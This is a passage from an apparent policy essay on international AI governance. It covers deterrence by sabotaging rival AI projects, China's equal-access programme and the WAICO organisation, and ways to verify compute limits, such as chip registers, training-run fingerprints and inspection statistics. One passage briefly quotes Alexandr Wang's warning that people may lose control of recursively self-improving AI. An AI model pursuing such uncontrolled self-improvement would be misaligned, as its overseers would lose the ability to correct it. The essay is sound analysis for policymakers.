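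According to *Against racing to AGI*, if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But the same defences also protect against theft, so a company that left its model weights exposed to reassure Beijing would also leave them exposed to criminals.

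The theory also assumes that a saboteur can find the project and disable it. This would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites, which is one reason the MIRI draft treaty would restrict research on that technique. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres are enormous and emit heat, which is a good answer as long as frontier training needs such sites. Destroying a data centre would also leave intact any copies of the weights stored elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while but would not stop AI permanently, which is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja now claim.

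Wang returned to the subject on 22 November 2026 in an essay on X. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He called for the whole industry to depart from its default path. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes a second post, in which he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and praised Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their compute on serving customers instead of on self-improvement. Neither outlet reports that he repeated or withdrew the argument for sabotage. He is worried about the same activity as in 2025, but here he appeals to companies to restrain themselves, although according to the theory of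 deterrence rivals cannot count on such restraint.

### Talks for people who do not trust agreements

Almost everyone in this camp still sees some use in talking to China. Bessent describes the new dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while the two countries go on competing. Colby's Pentagon takes a similar approach to conventional forces. The Korea Times reports that American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. Ferguson thinks broad arms control for AI is very unlikely, but that the two countries may still cooperate to keep models from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists. None of this requires either side to give up its lead. Talks can also be used to gather intelligence, as Jeannette Chu argued.

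Dodge and Hochberg are the exception in regarding multilateral AI governance as a diversion at best and, in practice, a means of attack. They cite China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they think would let Beijing write the rules and extract technology from the countries ahead of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja want talks to do much more than control crises. They would have governments discuss their red lines continually and later verify the location of chips and inspect data centres with the help of AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to get reluctant states to negotiate and to make any agreement they sign enforceable. The MIRI draft treaty is similar and would also let its members disrupt a forbidden project. Hendrycks and Khoja's plan would require openness from both sides. A government that values talks mainly for what it can learn about its rival has little reason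 to reveal as much in return, but deterrence by sabotage is safer if Washington and Beijing can each see what the other is building.

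## The case for peaceful use with equal access to technology

China's government also wants AI to serve peaceful ends and stay under human control, but it insists that no country should be denied the technology because another country cites a security risk. American supporters of limits rarely make this demand. Many developing countries at least partly agree with China, because a promise of benign use seems unfair to them if a few countries keep the means of breaking it.

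### China's programme

The main statement of this case is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It wants AI made available on open-source terms, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. China names no country, but American export controls are the obvious target. It also asks developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It asks only for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, which is much vaguer than its demands about trade.

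China restated these aims in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as an international public good. In a July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for better measures against loss of control (*Full text*, 2026). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and warned that unequal access could create a "new historical injustice".

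Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places average 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. The offer includes no advanced chips, which China itself is short of. In practice, equal access would mostly mean Chinese models that anyone can download, and help using them.

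China also has a commercial interest in this. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many AI models. In the week to 6 September 2026, Chinese models handled about half of the text that passed through OpenRouter. It was the nineteenth week in a row that they handled more than American models.

### Why access matters to the bargain

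For Beijing, access to chips is part of any fair limit on AI, not a separate trade dispute. Suppose the United States and China both promised to use AI only for medicine, science and business, but Washington kept its export controls. The United States could break the promise at once with the chips already in its data centres, while China might need years to build comparable capacity. American officials would also decide which Chinese customers counted as peaceful each time they granted or refused an export licence.

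The argument is strong against unverified promises, the only kind the two governments have made so far, but weaker against an agreement with inspectors who could check both American and Chinese data centres. Equal access would also give both sides the means to break out of an agreement quickly. It would do little to help most developing countries catch up with either power, since few could afford to train a frontier model even if they were free to buy the chips.

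China's position resembles the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. The 2023 initiative includes a similar right to AI for everyone, but no requirement to open data centres to inspection. China is also one of the five countries that the nuclear treaty allows to keep their weapons, so it benefits from an inequality there much like the one it objects to in AI.

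### The 2021 vote on "peaceful uses"

China took this argument to the UN General Assembly in a 2021 draft resolution, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Zhang (2021), in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution*, reports that it was the first arms-control measure China had proposed there in 30 years. The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), doesn't mention AI. The resolution had 27 sponsors, including Russia.

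The resolution recognises an "inalienable right" of all states to exchange equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. The wording closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty but extends the right from nuclear energy to technology in general. The resolution urges states to drop any restrictions that conflict with their obligations, and asks the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, including on "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. China's representative complained of the "abuse" of export controls, according to Huang in the South China Morning Post.

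The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*). The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021), so well under half of the UN's 193 members voted for it.

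The delegates' explanations in the committee are more informative than the vote totals. Vietnam voted in favour because it held that all states have a right to technology for peaceful purposes. Singapore also voted in favour, but thought the text was compatible with strong controls that don't hamper legitimate trade. Switzerland voted against because it thought two paragraphs wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export controls. The United States also voted against. At the same meeting, Britain, speaking for itself, France and the United States about a different draft, said that the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons give no state a right to technologies or sensitive materials.

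Several large developing countries, including Brazil, India, Mexico and Argentina, abstained. Brazil supported the right to technology but recognised national controls against the spread of weapons. It regretted that the sponsors had not taken up proposals to balance the text. Mexico praised the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of mostly richer countries coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Argentina said such groups exist because states had failed to agree on controls inside the UN. The vote suggests that many developing countries want better access to technology but don't want to condemn export controls altogether.

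The Assembly adopted a second resolution with the same title in 2022. The *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the aim as protecting every state's right to the peaceful use of science and technology while preventing the spread of weapons.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has since founded its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* also includes Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United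 States, India or any EU member. Iran and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

RCC, a body of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO's aims include widening access to AI technologies and services. Its members are to share experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and bring AI into industry and medicine. None of these tasks involves capping anyone's AI or inspecting data centres. WAICO could help a health ministry choose and run a model,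 but it would not let the United States or China check what the other's military was doing with AI.

WAICO's legal position also fits awkwardly with China's call for rules made at the UN. In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. But WAICO is an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its headquarters are in China, and American critics such as Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to write the organisation's rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was more welcoming. Xinhua reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI for everyone.

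### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

The dispute over access shaped China's response when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay on 12 September 2026. He argued, as OhmyNews summarises it, that the United States could slow down only as much as its lead over China allowed. Amodei also wanted to ban sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. He thought such measures could greatly widen the American lead within three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*.

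Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, answered on 14 September that AI concerns the common welfare of humanity and that all sides should make it open, inclusive and beneficial (Wu and Cao, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, 2026). He said that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked him to explain further and to say how China judged the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons (Guancha, *事关AI风险，中方再回应*, 2026). According to Lianhe Zaobao, the ministry answered by calling for "true multilateralism", saying that individual countries or companies could hardly find a workable solution and that the rules needed broad agreement among all countries.

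Guo rejected Amodei's terms, but he did not say that China would never slow down. China's commerce ministry had said on 9 September that it was ready for constructive talks with Washington on an equal footing. OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objects less to a slowdown than to American companies setting its terms. A Chinese state-media post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* similarly describes American "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by those companies. OhmyNews's reading is plausible, but no government has tested it by offering China a slowdown on equal terms. Insisting that every country must agree first would also suit a country that wants time to catch up.

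### Where Russia differs

Russia supports most of China's programme for civilian AI. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the Russian government accepted the WAICO agreement by Decree No. 1532, which took effect on 26 November 2026. The site gives the same date for the agreement, though it may apply only to the decree. Moscow also promotes its approach to AI at the UN and in groupings such as BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, where the United States has no veto.

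China says it is open to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia is not. At the UN disarmament committee in 2021, Russia's representative called the rule of consensus "inviolable". China also favours decisions by consensus, but Russia has been more willing to use the rule to stop talks from starting. Their interests in equal access also differ, because China has models to export and wants chips, while Russia has no frontier models to share and would mainly be a customer.

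### Conduct, open models and the meaning of "peaceful"

Critics reply that China's conduct doesn't match its programme. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, as quoted in The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs to copy its abilities. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

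China's critics can point to its voting record. On the day the UN committee approved the "peaceful uses" draft, 166 states backed a separate text urging compliance with arms control agreements, and only China, North Korea and Iran opposed it. China's delegate said his country supported its basic elements, but he objected to America's own record of compliance and noted that Washington had lobbied against China's draft. Opposing the text for that reason was a poor way to reassure states that worry about Chinese cheating.

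At home, China regulates AI in some detail, but mainly to protect public order. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services they offer the public could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover systems that aren't offered to the public, so they don't limit what the army does. MIRI also cites the third version of a national AI safety framework, which a Chinese standards committee issued in 2026. China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and in Spain in February, China declined to sign the voluntary principles on military AI. None of this clearly breaks the 2023 initiative, because its call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" rules out very little.

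American conduct is open to similar criticism, and Chinese hypocrisy would not make one-sided control of chips any fairer. But China's record matters to a government deciding whether to give up its controls in exchange for a Chinese promise.

Open access also spreads dangerous capabilities. The 2023 initiative calls for both open-source AI and joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminals. These aims conflict once a published model can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. China would presumably reply by pointing to its proposal for stricter management of riskier systems. Developers could offer the most dangerous models to foreign hospitals and universities only through an API. But those users would then depend on a developer that could cut them off, or whose government could, and China wants to end that kind of dependence.

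Restricting access to a model also creates risks for those left out. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos to try to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals. Chinese officials feared that someone could use it against China, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Deccan Chronicle. Both concerns are reasonable. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lianhe Zaobao that some of Amodei's proposed restrictions could be justified on security grounds, but that they would become competition policy if they were judged by whether they slowed China down. He suggested starting with limited risks that the United States and China both want to avoid and can verify.

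Sun's test still requires the two sides to agree on which uses are harmful, and China's texts do not settle that. The 2021 resolution claims a right to technology for peaceful purposes without defining "peaceful" or specifying who decides. Its sponsors could answer that the UN should settle the meaning with every state taking part. But governments disagree even about familiar technology. Under the AUKUS agreement, the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Huang quotes an observer who described the agreement as a "typical non-peaceful military exchange". The three governments regard it as consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the reactors will drive the submarines and Australia will not acquire nuclear weapons.

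## Whether harmful uses can be defined and detected

A ban on harmful uses of AI would have to define "harmful" in terms an inspector could check. Inspectors could check the size of a training run fairly well, because a large run takes a lot of equipment and leaves records. Harmful uses of a finished model are much harder to define, and outsiders often cannot see how people use the model at all.

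### Telling military AI from civilian AI

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. They consider how widely armies and businesses use a technology, and how easily outsiders can tell its military form from its civilian one. Outsiders can judge this by the technology's appearance, how engineers develop it, where armies deploy it and how quickly someone could convert it. When the two forms are hard to tell apart, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access lets them see a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement.

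Long-range rockets show how much the first feature can matter. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union was launching satellites and military missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so Washington wanted to inspect both space and missile facilities, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell the two apart from a distance, so Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. They also had political reasons to agree, and Vaynman and Volpe treat technology as only one of several influences.

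Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies. Those that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart include drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since 1970, spacecraft. States have agreed on almost no limits for this group, and the main exception, the ban on biological weapons, is very hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be just as hard to limit, because the signs of a military purpose lie deep in the software and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They call the obstacles to controlling military AI insurmountable. This is a forecast rather than a finding from their data, since they left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, including AI.

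Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outline workable ways to verify some agreements on AI, but expect detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles. That forecast looks sound for drones whose autonomy is a software setting. Two drones can have the same frame, camera and processor, but one waits for an operator to approve each strike and the other attacks on its own. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the software, and would then learn how the army recognises targets and copes with jamming. Even then, the army could change the setting the day after the inspection.

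Cyber defence is hard to separate from attack. Searching software for flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did, is the same task for both, and the difference lies in what people do with the results. A ban on training models on code for breaking into computers would be easy to write, but defenders need to study that code too. States could instead promise to tell software makers about every flaw they find, but nobody outside an intelligence agency would know if it kept some back.

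A usable definition is more likely in biology. All three powers have renounced biological weapons, so negotiators would only have to agree on how to recognise help with making one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, suggests requiring developers to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any serious risk before wide release. An agreement could also keep certain genetic sequences out of training data, but vaccine researchers may need some of the same data, so somebody would have to license exceptions. Today's tests also give only limited evidence of how dangerous a model is.

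Inspectors would not have to judge anyone's purpose if the rules covered only what goes into a model or how well it does on a test. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests rules on properties that inspectors could measure, such as the total compute, the kind of data, the share of training done by trial and error, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests.

A cap on compute avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because inspectors don't have to distinguish military from civilian training runs if both count towards the same limit. But the cap also restricts hospitals, and Baker and colleagues accept that small systems, which it would miss, may often be enough for narrow military tasks. They also warn that checking whether a developer followed a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule prevents the harm.

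Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when technology is this hard to inspect, states should regulate behaviour instead. A rule against disabling a hospital's computers, for example, concerns an effect everyone can see. But other states can respond only after the damage is done.

### What an inspector might learn

Even a clear rule may fail because an honest state refuses to let anyone check its compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why rivals go on arming when an agreement would save both of them money, because a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors. The paper argues that states refuse because inspectors also see other things, such as how best to attack the base they are visiting. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the monitoring side too great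 a military advantage, and sometimes no amount of monitoring does both.

In their mathematical model, a state is tempted to arm in secret, and a rival rewards it for not arming. The state loses the reward once the rival discovers the cheating. In each round, secret arming succeeds with probability λ, and the rival then finds out anyway. If the arming has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. A cheating state therefore loses its reward in a given round with probability λ + τ(1 − λ).

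Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 10% and spies and satellites give a τ of 20%. The chance of losing the reward is then 28%. If inspections raised τ to 80%, the chance would rise to 82%, and a reward about a third as large would deter the same cheating. So inspections make an agreement much easier to sustain, provided they reveal nothing else. In the model, though, openness can also worsen the inspected state's prospects in a war, and if it worsens them too much, no deal is possible.

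Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Most American-Soviet agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

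The trade-off is worse for AI than for missiles in one respect, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself. The algorithms and training data are also worth stealing. The locations of data centres are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a government that expects rivals to sabotage its AI projects still has a reason to keep the locations secret, since rivals could use them to choose targets.

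Software might ease the problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack and colleagues' project was based, describes an ideal check as one that proves a state is obeying the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. A computer could examine the model and show inspectors only whether the model had passed. This would work if both governments trusted the computer, and much of the research on verification is about how to give them reason to.

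### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Shavit's paper proposed a way to monitor large training runs through the chips that carry them out. Baker and colleagues build on it and set out four things inspectors would need to establish:

1. The state has described truthfully what its declared chips were doing.
2. The agreement permits that work.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
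4. The state has no large, hidden collection of chips.

A cheater would choose whichever of these four options inspectors check least well, so strong checks on the other three would do little to prevent cheating. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

The natural first step is to count chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory onwards, as under the MIRI draft treaty, but check only random samples. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting people who buy only a few. The main gap is the chips already sold. Shavit put these at hundreds of thousands in early 2023 and thought governments might be unable to find some of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips that year. A register that began today would depend on owners honestly declaring the chips they already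 had.

On a site visit, inspectors would compare the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips with the register and look for signs of tampering. If an owner didn't want foreigners in the building, staff could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral place. Inspectors could also visit data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, and could install cameras. Nuclear inspectors already use such methods, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of their tools with what AI would need. These visits would confirm that the declared chips were where they should be, but would reveal little about how they had been used.

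Satellites, including those with infrared sensors, can help find large undeclared data centres. Their images give inspectors a reason to visit a site but don't prove what is inside it. A state could also disguise the building or put it underground, but that would cost more and probably require more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

Inspectors could learn more from power readings taken inside a data centre. If a company reported a small job but the meters showed its chips working hard for a month, its report would be incomplete. Power use can also indicate roughly whether chips were training a model or running one, though not what the model was for. Engineers can't yet predict a declared job's power use precisely, so a small forbidden job could go undetected within the margin of error.

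### Checking what the chips did

Shavit proposes that chips save evidence of their work. During training, each chip holds part of the model in its memory. At random moments, built-in software would record that part and calculate a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the numbers. The developer would keep a fuller record of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could later ask which run produced a particular fingerprint. Since repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, they could repeat short stretches of it on computers they trusted and check whether the results matched.

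This method needs more research before rivals can rely on it. Computers don't reproduce a training run exactly, so inspectors would have to accept an approximate match, and a dishonest developer might fake a record that came close enough. Researchers have devised tests for such fakes but have not fully solved the problem. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way for a chip to detect when it was training a model. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from the logging, and inspectors could vouch only for the others.

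Security features inside the chips could make the records harder to fake. One, secure boot, allows a chip to start only with approved software. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing that data to each other. The British government's AI Security Institute has used versions of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test AI safety without exposing confidential material. The pilot suggests the method can work when all the parties want it to.

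A government trying to defeat the system would be a much harder test. Baker and colleagues describe the track record of chip security as mixed at best, since individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust chips designed by American companies, or the United States would have to trust chips designed by Chinese ones. Even the MIRI researchers expect to wait years for chips that inspectors could rely on.

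Inspectors could instead attach separate devices that both sides had examined. Some would measure power use, and others, called network taps, would record samples of the data passing between chips. The chips would not have to be replaced, but the most thorough taps would require new networking equipment, and precise monitoring might take millions of devices. Each government would also want proof that the devices contained nothing for spying or sabotage.

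Under a stricter design, chips or servers would block forbidden work. This would enforce the limits as well as check compliance, but few governments would want a rival to be able to switch off their computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

This research has received little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the best-known family of monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for controls in AI hardware. Even at the upper end, the total is less than the $15 million price of 500 chips at $30,000 each.

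### What employees and spies could reveal

Whistleblowing and interviews need the least new technology. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. An agreement could let employees see some of their employer's declarations and report false ones anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors meet staff regularly in person, to make it harder for a state to silence the staff. In interviews, employees who had agreed to lie might contradict one another.

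Whether employees would tell foreign inspectors about forbidden work depends largely on how frightened or loyal they are. Someone in a secret military project in China, Russia or the United States could go to prison for talking, and might not believe a promise of anonymity. A government could also confine the work to a small group that it vetted and watched. The group could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the programming.

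Spying can uncover a violation at any stage, from a hidden purchase of chips to a secret training run, without the other side's permission. But a government that finds proof this way may be unable to share it without exposing its source, and countries with weaker intelligence services would then have to take its word.

The table gives a rough judgement of how ready each method is. It relies mainly on Baker and colleagues' assessment from July 2025.

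| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds how many chips, and where | Misses older chips that owners don't declare | Could start with new chips |
| Site visits | Whether declared chips are in place | Show little about use | Could start once states allow access |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared buildings | Miss disguised sites | Available now |
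| Power sensors | Whether chips did more than their owner declared | Small jobs fall within the margin of error | Need research and equipment |
| Training records | How a developer trained a model | Vulnerable to convincing fakes | Need research |
| Network taps | What passed between chips | The best versions need new hardware | Need research and production |
| Chip security features | The fullest account of a chip's work | Present versions are probably breakable | Early versions exist; strong ones will probably take years |
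| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Fear, loyalty and small teams | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, without the other side's consent | Proof is hard to share | In use now |

The methods would work better together, because a state trying to fool a power sensor would need engineers who might become whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. Harack and colleagues also see workable approaches, even under what IAPS describes as deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. But neither group claims the technical checks are ready. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on registers, visits, spies and employees. These are better at finding a large hidden project than at proving what happened inside a declared one.

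Inspectors would often find something suspicious without being able to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and in serious cases demand that its owner temporarily stop using the chips. An accused government might refuse because it was guilty, or because it thought its rival wanted a closer look for other reasons.

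### How hard it is to hide a large training run

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Shavit gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a chip sustained 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, the calculation would be:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds on one chip, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

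With 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity. A government could use fewer chips, but the run would take about 290 days with 10,000 and nearly eight years with 1,000. Hiding such a run would be very hard, especially from a rival already watching chip sales and large construction projects.

If the chips were in declared data centres, inspectors would need to examine few of them. Suppose a company has a million chips, and 100,000 of them keep training a model for 29 days after it has passed the limit. Each of these chips saves a fingerprint at random times, on average once every ten days, the rate in Shavit's example. The chance that one of them saves at least one fingerprint in 29 days is 1 − e⁻²·⁹, or about 94%. Since a tenth of the company's chips took part, a chip chosen at random has about a 9.4%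 chance of holding evidence. Inspectors who examined 24 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of finding evidence on at least one.

Fingerprints saved before a training run reached the limit would not prove a violation, because the company might have stopped in time. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the permitted size. It also assumes that the saved records are genuine or that inspectors can detect tampering, so the 24 inspections would depend on the unfinished security work.

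Spreading the run over more time doesn't help the cheat much. If the run used a tenth as many chips, each inspection would be less likely to find evidence, but the run would last through about ten times as many rounds of inspection. Owning more chips does help, because the forbidden run then uses a smaller share of them. Shavit estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 samples a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 nuclear inspectors in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but many more have been sold since, so more inspectors might be needed today.

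### How easy it is to hide a small misuse

Inspectors are less likely to catch a cheat once a model has been trained, because a forbidden use may need only a few chips. Suppose eight of the company's million chips are helping to plan a cyberattack. Inspectors would have to examine about 250,000 chips at random to have a 90% chance of picking even one of the eight. They might then find a permitted model in that chip's memory, with nothing to show whether the user was a defender or an attacker.

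A state could also run the model somewhere inspectors never go. Shavit warns that people can copy weights undetectably and run some models on ordinary consumer hardware. He doesn't propose monitoring that hardware, because he considers surveillance of people's personal computers ethically unacceptable. His scheme is meant to stop developers from creating dangerous models, and he treats the spread of existing ones as a separate problem.

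Baker and colleagues see a possible exception for models whose owners keep the weights secret. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips could unlock them, which might give inspectors a record of every use, even a small one. This would require strong chip security, which doesn't yet exist, and it would not cover models whose weights are already public. The developer's customers, including its own government, would also have to accept that inspectors' systems could track their use.

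### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would become less effective each year, even if everyone obeyed it. The MIRI researchers estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match a given model by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a developer could match the banned model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. With the same type of chip running for the same 29 days, the developer would need about 11,000 chips after two years, 1,200 after four and 140 after six. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further. The rate is uncertain, but even much slower progress would eventually let developers match the banned model without exceeding the limit.

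Governments could lower the limit to keep up, as the MIRI draft treaty allows, but inspectors would then have to watch much smaller groups of chips. Many universities and companies could carry out a run on 140 chips, so the rule would affect far more harmless work. A government could also hide a run of that size much more easily than a $3 billion data centre.

Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to hold AI below a given level of ability indefinitely. They think verification would be most useful for monitoring the newest and largest models, so that governments could learn what these can do and prepare defences before others can build similar models cheaply. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both would be costly, and limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce because ideas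 that make training cheaper can spread without any shipment of chips.

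## How mistrust affects the choice to hold back

Inspectors would miss many small misuses of AI, so a government deciding whether to hold back would have to guess at least some of what its rivals were doing. Two well-known articles on international politics explain why such guesses tend to be pessimistic even when nobody wants a conflict.

### When one state's safety alarms another

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the householder without threatening the neighbors. But when Britain kept a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, those ships could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

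AI that finds flaws in software creates the same problem, because it helps both defenders and attackers. A rival cannot see which use a government intends, so the cautious response is to build a similar system. Chinese officials feared Mythos even though Anthropic had reserved it for defenders. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues more generally that hedging that seems reasonable to one side looks like aggression to another.

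Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when leaders didn't know they were in it. A leader who thinks his own peaceful intentions are obvious will take a rival's complaint as a sign of guilt. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. The opposite mistake can be worse, as when British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. China's complaints about American chip controls are therefore weak evidence, by themselves, of what China would do with more chips.

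### Promises that a stronger state could break

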